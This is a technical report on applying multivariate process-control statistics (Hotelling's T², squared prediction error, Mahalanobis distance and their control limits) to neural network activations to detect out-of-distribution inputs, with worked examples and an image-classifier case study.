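# Monitoring neural network activations with multivariate process control: Hotelling and residual statistics

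## How factories monitor many measurements at once, and what is monitored in a network

Multivariate process control uses statistical methods to monitor many related measurements together. A factory records its sensor readings while production runs well, uses them to estimate the region where normal readings fall, and raises an alarm when a new set of readings falls outside it. The two main statistics are Hotelling's T², which measures distance within the main directions of normal variation, and the squared prediction error (SPE), which measures distance away from those directions. A neural network also produces many correlated numbers for each input, and researchers now compute the same two statistics on those numbers to find inputs unlike the ones the network normally handles.

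### Variation, control limits and false alarms

Quality engineers sort the differences between items from a production line by their origin. Common-cause variation is part of the process itself and is present even when nothing has gone wrong. Special-cause variation, also called assignable-cause variation, comes from a particular event. *Using control charts to detect variation in a process*, from the software company Minitab, gives the example of a factory that makes moulded plastic toys. Small differences in one supplier's plastic make the toys' strength vary slightly from batch to batch, while a change to a less reliable supplier shifts it immediately. Someone can find and remove the cause of that shift, but looking for a particular cause of the ordinary batch-to-batch differences would waste time.

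The control chart is a tool for telling these apart. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched its modern form in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at its normal average and a control limit on either side. Industry usually sets the limits three standard deviations from the centre line. If the measurement follows a normal distribution, a reading falls outside those limits by chance with probability 0.0027. This is the false-alarm rate, the share of observations that raise an alarm when nothing is wrong.

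For independent observations, the reciprocal of the false-alarm rate is the in-control average run length, the expected number of observations until a false alarm. This is about 370 observations at a rate of 0.0027 and 100 at a rate of 1%. Individual waits vary widely around the average. At 1%, half of them end within 69 observations.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a convention, and the resulting false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the data. NIST gives the example of a count that follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.8. The distribution is skewed, so the chance of a reading above the upper limit is 0.009, several times the 0.00135 for a normal distribution. Some engineers add the Western Electric rules, which also respond to patterns such as eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line. These rules make a chart more sensitive to slow drifts, but they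 also shorten the average wait for a false alarm from 371 points to about 92.

Engineers use control charts in two stages. In Phase I they examine past readings to check whether the process was stable, discard readings with a known special cause, and compute control limits from the rest. In Phase II they compare each new reading with those limits. A process is in control while it varies only as the Phase I data did, and out of control otherwise.

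"In control" therefore means predictable, but not necessarily good. A machine that consistently drills holes two millimetres too wide is in control. Engineers judge the holes against specification limits, which state what the product needs in order to work. They compute control limits only from the process's past behaviour, so a control chart doesn't show whether the holes meet the specification.

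### Why separate charts miss a broken relationship

Plants rarely have one measurement to watch. The obvious extension is a chart for each sensor, and it fails in two ways.

False alarms become more likely as more measurements are charted separately. If *p* independent measurements each have a false-alarm rate of 0.0027, the chance that at least one chart raises a false alarm on a given observation is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^*p*. With 100 measurements the chance is about 24%, or about one observation in four. With 1,000 it is 93%. Widening the limits on each chart lowers the overall rate but makes the other failure worse.

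The other failure occurs when measurements are correlated. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with 20 samples of four items each, and two measurements, x1 and x2, on every item. The covariance matrix implies a correlation of about 0.92, so a high x1 nearly always comes with a high x2. When x1 and x2 are charted separately, all 20 sample averages fall within the limits on both charts. On a joint chart, the limit is an ellipse around the normal points, and the averages for samples 10 and 20 fall outside it.

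Calculations from the same covariance matrix show that separate charts can miss a large departure. Three-standard-deviation limits for the average of four items run from about 38 to 83 for x1 and from about 7 to 30 for x2. A new sample averaging 75 for x1 and 11 for x2 would raise no alarm on either chart, because each average is about two standard deviations from its own centre. But when x1 averages 75, the normal relationship predicts an x2 average of about 25, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. An average of 11 is almost ten standard deviations below that prediction. A healthy process would almost never produce this pair, though 75 and 25 together would be routine. *Multivariate Control Chart*, from the statistics-software company JMP, gives the everyday example of a tall woman with small feet, who stands out even though tall women and women with small feet are both common.

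Phase I can require fitting the ellipse more than once. In the same data, sample 6 falls outside the ellipse after samples 10 and 20 are removed and the ellipse is refitted. Removing sample 6 as well leaves 17 samples and a slightly different ellipse. The chapter tells the analyst to look for a cause each time, because the cause is worth knowing and each deletion changes the definition of normal. It also recommends at least 25 samples for a chart of a single measurement and more for a chart of several.

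Multivariate monitoring replaces separate intervals with one normal operating region, the set of measurement vectors that raise no alarm. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, trace the approach to a 1947 paper in which the statistician Harold Hotelling applied it to bombsights. They also repeat four requirements that J. Edward Jackson set for any such procedure. It must show whether the process is in control, have a stated overall probability of a false alarm, account for the relationships among the variables, and help identify any problem. Separate charts control the overall false-alarm probability poorly and ignore the relationships among the variables. They have an advantage on the last requirement, because an alarm on the temperature chart at least points to temperature.

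With hundreds of sensors, the normal region is usually long in a few directions and thin in the rest. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009) observe in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* that only a few events drive a process at any one time, and that the many measurements reflect those events in different ways. In JMP's simulated example of a book-cover printer, three directions account for over 94% of the variation in 13 daily measurements of colour and shape. Engineers therefore use T² for the long directions and SPE for the thin ones.

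### Activations as sensor readings

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for one input is its activation. Each number in the activation is called a coordinate and is the output of one artificial neuron. An activation of 16 numbers is a point in a 16-dimensional space, just like a set of 16 simultaneous sensor readings.

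The designer of a monitor has to choose which layer to measure. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) compares the raw input, the final output and the layers in between. The raw input is usually too complex. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and most changes in them don't affect what the image shows. The final output often carries too little information. An image classifier typically produces scores that sum to one across the known classes, so a network trained only on ten classes, such as cats and trucks, still gives a picture of a kangaroo a full set of scores. The layers in between have discarded much of the irrelevant detail but retain more information than the final scores. Malinovskaya and colleagues monitor a layer close to the output that summarises each image in 16 numbers.

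Much of the work on classifiers uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Training pushes that layer to arrange images so that a simple final step can separate the classes. Images of one class therefore tend to form a cluster there, and a control ellipse can describe the cluster's centre and shape.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual subspace of principal component analysis, where SPE is measured. Each vector has the same length at every layer, often several thousand coordinates in a large model, so an engineer can apply the same monitoring formulas after any layer. A prompt of 200 tokens gives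 200 vectors at each layer, and the designer has to decide whether to monitor every vector, only the one at the last token, or an average. That choice determines what counts as one observation, and therefore what a 1% false-alarm rate means.

| In the plant | In the network |
|---|---|
| Sensor | One coordinate of an activation |
| All sensor readings at one moment | The activation for one input or one token |
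| Operating mode, such as a product grade | Class of image or topic of text |
| Batch | Prompt or conversation |
| Records of healthy production | Reference set of normal inputs |
| Special cause | Out-of-distribution input (one from a source unlike the reference data), attack or other departure |

Some rows match more closely than others. Operating modes carry over well. A plant that makes several grades of a product can have a separate normal region for each, since a temperature that is routine for one grade may indicate a fault in another. Malinovskaya and colleagues likewise build one reference set per class. A batch resembles a conversation in that both have a beginning, an end and a sequence of dependent readings between them. The sensor is the weakest match, because engineers know a thermocouple's unit, location and what it measures, while most coordinates of a residual stream have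 an index but no agreed meaning.

### Monitoring with a network, and monitoring the network

A much larger literature, easily confused with this subject, uses neural networks to monitor factories, so an alarm concerns the factory rather than the network. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) surveys this work, which includes networks that inspect product images. In a recent example, *VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, on historical process records. The method flags suspect records and continues training without them, because faulty readings left in the Phase I data distort the estimate of normal behaviour and can hide the faults an engineer wants to find.

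When the network is the monitored process, its activations replace the sensor readings, and an alarm means that the network is processing something unlike its reference set. The rest of this report concerns this use. Malinovskaya and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no earlier work that applied control charts to networks in this way under realistic conditions, with scarce labels during deployment and various kinds of network. They deliberately adopted the full control-chart procedure, including Phase I and Phase II, control limits, and a false-alarm rate equal to the reciprocal of the average run length.

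Machine-learning researchers had independently developed a similar method for out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs that come from a different source than the training data. One of their standard scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from a reference mean after scaling each direction by its normal variance. Process engineers use the same quantity in Hotelling's chart. Malinovskaya and colleagues attribute the lack of a common benchmark to different fields developing comparable methods separately.

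Because of this separation, the two fields also report results differently. Quality-control statisticians fix a false-alarm rate and then count how many real changes the chart detects. Machine-learning researchers more often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of abnormal cases detected against the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, as the alarm limit is lowered from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three abnormal inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The abnormal input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every abnormal case scores higher than every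 normal one.

The AUROC does not depend on a control limit, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but an unreliable predictor of how one will perform in service. Consider two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first scores 90% of abnormal inputs above every normal input and the remaining 10% below every normal input, so it can catch 90% of abnormal inputs without a false alarm. The second scores every abnormal input above 90% of the normal inputs but below the remaining 10%. To hold its false-alarm rate to 1%, an operator must set the limit above every abnormal input's score, and the detector then catches nothing. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a busy system. A service that receives a million normal prompts a day, with one observation per prompt, would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily.

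## The two statistics: distance inside the normal subspace and distance away from it

T² and SPE come from the same principal component analysis (PCA) model of the reference set. PCA finds the directions in which the reference data vary most.

The SAS manual *The MVPMODEL Procedure* traces PCA to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. Hotelling's T² chart followed in 1947. Jackson and Mudholkar's *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979) proposed tests for the part of an observation that the main components do not explain.

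### From the reference set to scores

An analyst starts with *n* reference vectors of *p* measurements each and subtracts their mean from every vector, so that distances are measured from the centre of the normal data. The analyst then chooses a scale, because PCA depends on units. The variance of a pressure is a million times larger in pascals than in kilopascals, and the first component tends to follow whichever measurement has the largest variance. According to MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, analysts most often divide each measurement by its standard deviation. For product-quality data they prefer to scale by the specification limits, so that each deviation is weighted by its importance. The coordinates of an activation have no conflicting units, so scaling them is optional. Without scaling, the coordinates with the largest variances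 have the most influence on the components.

The analyst then computes the covariance matrix, a *p*-by-*p* table of the measurements' variances and covariances, and finds its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors. The reference data vary most along v₁, and each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ. The first *k* eigenvectors span the principal subspace, and the remaining *p* − *k* span the residual subspace.

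A new vector x has a score tᵢ in each direction, which is its position along vᵢ relative to the reference mean m:

tᵢ = vᵢ · (x − m)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

In an example with three measurements, the eigenvectors are (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3, with eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.04. The standard deviations along these directions are the square roots of the eigenvalues, 3, 1 and 0.2, so the normal data form a thin plate that is longer than it is wide. If we keep *k* = 2 components, the principal subspace is the plane of the plate.

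Point A differs from the mean by 1.53, 1.93 and 2.07 in the three measurements. Each difference is less than 1.8 standard deviations, so a separate chart for each measurement would raise no alarm. A's score in the first direction is (2 × 1.53 + 2 × 1.93 + 2.07)/3 = 3, and its scores in the other two are 1 and 0.6. Point B has scores of 10.5, 0 and 0.1.

### T²: distance within the principal subspace

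T² divides each squared score by the variance along its direction and adds the results for the retained components:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

For A, T² is 9/9 + 1/1 = 2. For B, it is 110.25/9 = 12.25. Dividing by the variance matters because three units is one standard deviation along v₁ but three along v₂, so the same distance is more unusual along v₂. When *k* = 2, points with equal T² lie on an ellipse around the mean.

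B's measurements are extreme, but they relate to one another almost exactly as normal measurements do. In the earlier example of heights and feet, B would be an exceptionally tall woman with correspondingly large feet.

T² can also detect broken relationships if it includes the direction in which they break. In *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, Kourti and MacGregor (1995) simulated a polyethylene reactor with increasing amounts of fouling in its first zone. T², computed from five properties of the process and its product using all five directions, detected the fouling in every case. A separate chart for each property would have missed two of the fouled observations, because only the combination of properties was abnormal.

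### SPE: distance from the principal subspace

The retained components give a reconstruction of x, which is the nearest point to x in the principal subspace:

x̂ = m + t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₖvₖ

The residual e is the difference x − x̂, and SPE is its squared length:

SPE = e₁² + e₂² + … + eₚ²

A's reconstruction differs from the mean by 1.33, 2.33 and 1.67. Subtracting these from A's actual differences from the mean leaves a residual of (0.2, −0.4, 0.4), so SPE is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36. The example has only one residual direction, so SPE also equals the square of the third score, 0.6². For B, SPE is 0.01.

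By Pythagoras's theorem, SPE equals the squared length of x − m minus the sum of the *k* squared scores, so an analyst can compute it without finding the residual eigenvectors. This saves a great deal of computation when an activation has thousands of coordinates. The NIPALS algorithm, which MacGregor and Kourti recommend for large numbers of variables, finds the components one at a time and can stop after *k*.

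Many authors call SPE the Q statistic or the distance to the model. JMP's *Statistical Details for Monitoring Statistics* (2026) also defines DModX, a version of SPE divided by a constant. Dividing both the statistic and its limit by the same constant does not change which observations raise an alarm.

T² on the retained components misses some faults because it depends only on x̂. If a kind of event absent from the reference data moves x perpendicular to the principal subspace, x̂ and T² don't change. MacGregor and Kourti therefore recommend charting T² and SPE together. They add that a high SPE means the PCA model isn't valid for that observation. When SPE is high, a low T² is therefore no evidence that the observation is normal.

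Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, compared the two statistics in a simulation. Three underlying variables plus noise determined the readings of six sensors. They fitted PCA to 1,000 normal samples and generated 2,000 faults, each adding an error between 0 and 5 to one randomly chosen sensor. SPE detected 78.4% of the faults and T² detected 25.7%.

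This difference reflects the type of fault. An error in one sensor breaks its relationship with the other five, which usually moves the reading off the principal subspace. An unusually large change in one of the underlying variables would move the sensors together in their normal pattern, so T² would detect it better.

### Theoretical control limits

The standard limits assume that normal data follow a multivariate normal distribution. Each score divided by its standard deviation is then a standard normal variable, independent of the others. The sum of the squares of *k* such variables follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. If the analyst knows the true mean and covariance, the 1% limit for T² is the 99th percentile of this distribution. For *k* = 2 the limit is 9.21, so B, with a T² of 12.25, raises an alarm, and A, with a T² of 2, does not.

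Usually the analyst has to estimate the mean and covariance from the reference set. Errors in the estimates make large values of T² more common, so the limit has to be higher. MacGregor and Kourti give a limit based on the F distribution, which for *k* directions is:

T² limit = [*k*(*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) / (*n*(*n* − *k*))] × F(*k*, *n* − *k*)

Here F(*k*, *n* − *k*) is the value that an F distribution with *k* and *n* − *k* degrees of freedom exceeds with the chosen false-alarm probability. For *k* = 2 and a 1% rate, the limit is 12.29 with 25 reference vectors, 9.85 with 100 and 9.27 with 1,000. With only 25 reference vectors, B's T² of 12.25 would fall just below the limit and raise no alarm.

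The F limit applies to a new observation that is independent of the reference set. The mean and covariance are estimated from the reference vectors, so the T² values of those vectors follow a different distribution, and Phase I needs a different limit. MacGregor and Kourti also note that the formulas change when each plotted point is an average of several observations. A monitor that averages activations over the tokens of a prompt would need limits for averages.

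The F limit is only approximate when the *k* directions are principal components, even for a new observation, because the formula assumes the directions were fixed in advance. PCA computes them from the same reference data used to estimate the variances.

SPE needs a different kind of limit because it doesn't divide by the variances. For normal data, it is a sum of squared standard normal variables, each multiplied by a residual eigenvalue. The example has one residual eigenvalue, 0.04, so the 1% limit is 0.04 × 6.63 = 0.27, where 6.63 is the 1% limit for a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. A raises an alarm because its SPE of 0.36 is above this limit, while B's SPE of 0.01 is well below it.

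When there are several unequal residual eigenvalues, the exact limit has no simple formula. Analysts commonly use one of two approximations. Both use the sum of the residual eigenvalues (θ₁) and the sum of their squares (θ₂), and one also uses the sum of their cubes (θ₃).

The statistician George Box's approximation replaces SPE with a multiple of a chi-squared variable that has the same mean and variance:

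SPE limit = (θ₂/θ₁) × χ²(θ₁²/θ₂)

Here χ² is the chi-squared limit for the number of degrees of freedom in brackets, which need not be whole.

Jackson and Mudholkar assume that the covariance matrix is known, which they consider reasonable for many quality-control applications. Their approximation treats a power of SPE as normally distributed:

SPE limit = θ₁ × [1 + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁² + z·h₀·√(2θ₂)/θ₁]^(1/h₀)

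h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

z comes from the standard normal distribution and is 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. For the single eigenvalue of 0.04, the formula gives 0.263, close to the exact 0.265.

Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, state that the two approximations are close when θ₂² is roughly equal to θ₁θ₃. The equality is exact when all the residual eigenvalues are equal. They consider the condition uncommon and recommend Box's limit.

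Both approximations can be poor when the eigenvalues are very unequal. With 21 residual directions, one with variance 1 and twenty with variance 0.1, the exact 1% limit is about 8.8. Box's formula gives 7.7, which about 1.8% of normal observations exceed. The Jackson–Mudholkar formula gives 11.2, which about 0.3% exceed. These errors arise even though the data are exactly Gaussian and the eigenvalues are known. Setting the limit from the SPE values of separate normal data avoids both formulas.

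The sign of h₀ matters in the Jackson–Mudholkar formula. Yu and Sun write √(2θ₂h₀²) where the version above has h₀√(2θ₂), and the two differ when h₀ is negative. With the same eigenvalues, h₀ is −0.42, and their version gives a limit of 1.0, well below the average SPE of 3 for normal data.

### The full Mahalanobis distance

Machine-learning researchers usually compute the Mahalanobis distance over all *p* directions. MacGregor and Kourti show that its square is a sum of two parts:

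full distance = [t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₖ²/λₖ] + [tₖ₊₁²/λₖ₊₁ + … + tₚ²/λₚ]

The left-hand bracket is T² on the retained components. The right-hand bracket covers the same residual directions as SPE but divides each squared score by its variance.

The full distance for A is 2 + 0.36/0.04 = 11. This is below 11.34, the 1% chi-squared limit for three directions, so A raises no alarm. The full distance for B is 12.25 + 0.01/0.04 = 12.5, which is above the limit, so B raises an alarm.

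A is three standard deviations from the plane of the plate, far enough to raise an alarm on a chart of that direction alone. The full distance includes this departure but also allows for normal variation in the other two directions, where A is unremarkable. With the full distance, the normal operating region is an ellipsoid that extends 0.67 on either side of the plane at its centre and 0.61 at A's position. With the T² and SPE charts together, the region is a flat elliptical disc that extends 0.52 on either side everywhere. A is 0.6 from the plane, so it is inside the ellipsoid but outside the disc.

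This dilution becomes severe with many directions. Suppose a fault shifts an observation by five standard deviations in one of 1,000 directions. A chart of that direction alone, with a 1% false-alarm rate, detects the fault about 99% of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, the limit for the full distance is 1,107, and the shift raises the average distance only from 1,000 to 1,025, so the full distance detects the fault about 4% of the time. SPE has the same weakness if the fault lies in one of many residual directions with similar variances.

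MacGregor and Kourti object to the full distance for almost the opposite reason. They argue that the directions with the smallest variances generally represent noise, and that dividing by a tiny variance turns a trivial deviation into an alarm. Suppose the standard deviation along one residual direction is 0.001. A shift of 0.02 is 20 standard deviations, so it adds 400 to the full distance but only 0.0004 to SPE. The full distance is better than SPE if such small shifts matter, but worse if they are only noise.

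A practical advantage of the full distance is that rescaling the measurements doesn't change it, whereas T² on *k* components and SPE both depend on the scale the analyst chose before PCA. But the full distance requires an invertible covariance matrix, and the matrix isn't invertible when some directions have zero variance in the reference set. This always happens when there are fewer reference vectors than measurements.

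### Choosing the number of components

A common rule is to keep just enough components to explain a fixed share of the total variance, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. *Monitoring multimode processes* (Zhang, Zhou and Chen, 2020) uses 95%. In the three-direction example, the total is 10.04. The first component explains 89.6% of it and the first two explain 99.6%, so the 95% rule gives *k* = 2.

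Kourti and MacGregor consider cross-validation perhaps the most reliable method for choosing the number of components. The analyst hides part of the reference data, fits the components to the rest, and keeps adding components as long as they improve predictions of the hidden values. Kourti and MacGregor report that two or three components are often enough to explain most of the predictable variation in an industrial process.

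If *k* is too small, ordinary variation ends up in the residual and hides small faults. With *k* = 1, A's SPE includes its second score and rises from 0.36 to 1.36. But the SPE limit rises from 0.27 to about 6.7, because it has to allow for the normal variance of 1 in that direction. A's T² falls to 1, so neither chart raises an alarm.

If *k* is too large, T² includes directions that contain mostly noise, and less of the space is left for SPE. When *k* = 3, the example has no residual subspace, so SPE is zero for every observation, and SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* produces no SPE chart. T² becomes the full distance, which is 11 for A and again too low for an alarm. A triggers an alarm only when *k* = 2, while B triggers one at all three possible values of *k*.

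The share of variance explained measures how well the components describe normal data, not how well the charts detect faults. An analyst who knows what kind of fault to expect can compare its contribution to SPE with the SPE limit for each *k*. A's shift of 0.6 off the plane contributes 0.36 to SPE, which is about 1.4 times the limit when *k* = 2 but only about 5% of it when *k* = 1.

### Two charts or a combined index

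Running two charts increases the overall false-alarm rate. For normal data with known parameters, T² and SPE are independent, so two charts with 1% limits raise at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of observations. The average run length falls from 100 to about 50. Even if the statistics are dependent, the overall rate can't exceed 2%.

An analyst who wants an overall false-alarm rate of 1% can set each chart to about 0.5%. In the example, this raises the T² limit from 9.21 to 10.60 and the SPE limit from 0.27 to 0.32. The charts still detect both A and B.

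Another solution is to combine the statistics. Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, introduced an index that divides each statistic by its own limit and adds the results:

combined index = T²/(T² limit) + SPE/(SPE limit)

The index's single control limit comes from a multiple of a chi-squared variable, as in Box's approximation for SPE. In Alcala and Qin's simulation of sensor faults, it detected 76.5% of the faults, nearly as many as SPE did.

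All of these statistics are weighted sums of squared scores. Qin (2003), in *Statistical process monitoring*, analysed several fault-detection indices within one framework. For the four discussed here, the differences lie in the weights:

| Statistic | Weight in a retained direction | Weight in a residual direction | 1% limit | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T² | 1/λᵢ | 0 | 9.21 | 2.00 | 12.25 (alarm) |
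| SPE | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 (alarm) | 0.01 |
| Full distance | 1/λᵢ | 1/λᵢ | 11.34 | 11.00 | 12.50 (alarm) |
| Combined index | 1/(9.21λᵢ) | 1/0.27 | 1.41 | 1.57 (alarm) | 1.37 |

The combined index detects A but misses B, the reverse of the full distance. Its limit is 1.41, so an observation can exceed the separate T² limit by a third and still raise no alarm if its SPE is very small. The index does better on observations that are moderately unusual in both T² and SPE. An observation at 80% of both separate limits has an index of 1.6 and raises an alarm, although neither chart would detect it alone.

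## Fitting the reference and setting alarm limits

The limits in the previous section work well when the reference set is much larger than the number of directions monitored. With activations, the reference set is often smaller than that number, because a layer may have thousands of coordinates while an engineer may have only a few hundred inputs known to be normal. T² is then much larger on new normal inputs than on the reference examples, so a limit taken from the reference examples is far too low.

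### More coordinates than examples

For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A reference set of 500 prompts, with one activation each, provides only about 2 million numbers from which to estimate them. After the engineer subtracts the mean, the 500 vectors span at most 499 directions. The estimated variance along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,597, is exactly zero, so the engineer can't compute the full Mahalanobis distance.

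When there are fewer coordinates (*p*) than reference examples (*n*), the engineer can compute T², but it behaves differently on the reference examples than on new data. The covariance matrix is estimated from the reference examples, so their T² values average exactly *p*(*n* − 1)/*n*, slightly less than *p*, whatever the distribution of the data.

A new example had no part in the estimate. If the data are Gaussian, its T² is a multiple of an F variable. The multiplier is the one in MacGregor and Kourti's control limit, with all *p* directions in place of *k*:

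T² = [*p*(*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) / (*n*(*n* − *p*))] × F

The F variable has *p* and *n* − *p* degrees of freedom, and its average is (*n* − *p*)/(*n* − *p* − 2). Multiplying the two gives the average T² of a new normal example:

average T² = *p*(*n*² − 1) / (*n*(*n* − *p* − 2))

With 200 reference examples and 50 coordinates, T² averages 49.8 on the reference examples and 67.6 on new ones. With 150 coordinates, the averages are 149 and 625.

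The inflation comes from the directions with the smallest estimated variances. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 150 directions. The eigenvalues estimated from 200 examples then range from about 0.02 to 3.5. The smallest belongs to a direction in which the 200 examples happen to vary little. A new example still has variance 1 in that direction, so dividing its squared score by 0.02 adds about 50 to T² on average, instead of about 1.

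The next table shows the effect on a chart with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% and 200 Gaussian reference examples. The fault is a shift of five standard deviations in one direction. The detection figures for an estimated covariance are based on the F limit, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Coordinates | Average T², reference examples | Average T², new examples | False alarms with the chi-squared limit | Detection, true covariance known | Detection, covariance estimated |
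|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2% | 87% | 83% |
| 50 | 49.8 | 67.6 | 27% | 44% | 30% |
| 150 | 149 | 625 | nearly 100% | 18% | 4% |

The F limit corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. At 150 coordinates, a limit taken from the reference examples' own T² values would cause false alarms on almost every new normal input. No reference example can have a T² above (*n* − 1)²/*n*, which is 198 here, and almost every new normal input would exceed even the largest of the reference values.

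### Truncation, diagonal covariance and shrinkage

If the engineer keeps only *k* = 10 principal components, T² behaves roughly as in the table's first row. SPE covers the remaining directions and works even when *p* exceeds *n*.

SPE is also too small on the reference examples, because PCA places the principal subspace as close to them as it can. Suppose each of 200 reference examples has 1,000 coordinates of pure noise with variance 1, and the analyst keeps 50 components. SPE then averages about 590 on the reference examples and about 955 on new ones. With 199 components, it would be zero on every reference example. Box's formula and the Jackson–Mudholkar formula use residual eigenvalues from the reference set, so they give limits that are much too low here.

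A diagonal covariance matrix keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets every correlation to zero, so it requires only *p* estimates. With 200 examples and 150 coordinates, the average T² on new Gaussian data falls from 625 to about 152. But the correlations were the reason for monitoring the measurements jointly. In the two-measurement example at the start of the report, the T² of the sample with averages of 75 and 11 drops from above 90 with the full covariance matrix to about 7.6 with the diagonal one, which raises no alarm.

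Shrinkage is a compromise between the full matrix and a very simple one. It replaces the estimated covariance matrix S with a weighted average:

S* = (1 − *a*)S + *a*μI

Here μ is the average eigenvalue of S, and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − *a*)λ + *a*μ, while the eigenvectors stay the same. An eigenvalue of zero becomes *a*μ, so the resulting matrix is invertible for any number of coordinates. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula that estimates from the data the weight *a* that minimizes the expected squared error in the matrix entries.

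T² uses the inverse of the matrix, though, where a small error in a small eigenvalue has a large effect. Point A from the previous section lies three standard deviations off the plane of normal variation. With 200 Gaussian reference examples, the best shrinkage weight by Ledoit and Wolf's criterion is only about 0.02, but it raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.04 to 0.10. A's full distance then falls from 11 to 5.5, while the 1% limit stays above 9. Shrinkage works well if the low-variance directions contain only noise, but it hides faults like A that break a tight relationship between variables.

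### A control chart on an image classifier

Malinovskaya and colleagues avoided the dimension problem by monitoring a layer with only 16 coordinates and using at least 2,000 reference images per class. For Gaussian data of that size, T² would average 16.0 on the reference images and 16.1 on new ones, so any large excess of false alarms must have another cause.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network on 50,000 images, and it classified 90.43% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They used the test images as the in-control data for Phase II. For the out-of-control data, they took 400 images from the companion collection CIFAR-100, 100 each of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, none of which is a class in CIFAR-10.

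Each class had its own reference set of training images that the network had classified correctly. The chart compares a new image with the reference set for its predicted class, because the true class is unknown during deployment.

The comparison uses data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a cloud of points. Mahalanobis depth is 1/(1 + T²), with T² computed over all 16 coordinates. Halfspace depth is the smallest share of the reference points on one side of any plane through the new point. Projection depth depends on how far the new point lies from the median, relative to the spread of the reference points, in the direction where this ratio is largest. An asymmetric version allows for skewed clouds.

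The chart then converts depth into a rank, *r*, the share of reference images whose depth is no greater than the new image's. It raises an alarm when *r* is at most 0.05. With Mahalanobis depth, this is the same as a T² chart whose limit is the 95th percentile of the reference images' T² values. The ranking requires no assumption about how the data are distributed, so the heavy tails discussed in the next section can't invalidate the limit.

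The alarm limit is set so that 5% of the reference images raise an alarm. Among the test images, between 30% and 54% did, depending on the depth function and the size of the reference set. The detection rate for the four new classes ranged from 73% to 93%. The table gives the results for Mahalanobis depth.

| Reference set | Alarms, all test images | Alarms, misclassified images | Alarms, correctly classified images | Detection of new classes |
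|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 most confident per class | 51% | 97% | 46% | 92% |
| 3,000 most confident per class | 43% | 95% | 38% | 88% |
| 4,000 most confident per class | 34% | 88% | 29% | 79% |
| 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 random per class | 21% | not reported | not reported | 62% |
| 30,000 from all classes together | 15% | not reported | not reported | 19% |

Malinovskaya and colleagues recommend asymmetric projection depth. With 4,000 reference images per class, a chart based on it raised alarms on 31% of the test images and detected 79% of the new ones. In a stream of the 10,000 test images and the 400 new ones, this chart would raise about 3,100 false alarms and 316 correct ones.

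Other outlier detectors did no better on the same layer. With 4,000 reference images per class, a method based on local density and another based on random decision trees each raised alarms on nearly 40% of the test images. A kernel density method raised alarms on only 7%, but it detected just 10% of the new images. Mahalanobis depth is also faster than most of the other depths, which took more than ten seconds per image with 3,000 reference images, whereas classifying an image takes less than a tenth of a second.

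### Why normal images raised so many alarms

Some of these alarms are arguably correct. When the network labels a cat as a dog, the chart compares the cat with the dog reference, and an alarm is a useful warning. The network misclassified 958 test images, fewer than a tenth of the total, and the charts raised alarms on about 92% of them on average. But even on correctly classified images, the alarm rate was 29% in the best Mahalanobis case, almost six times the nominal rate.

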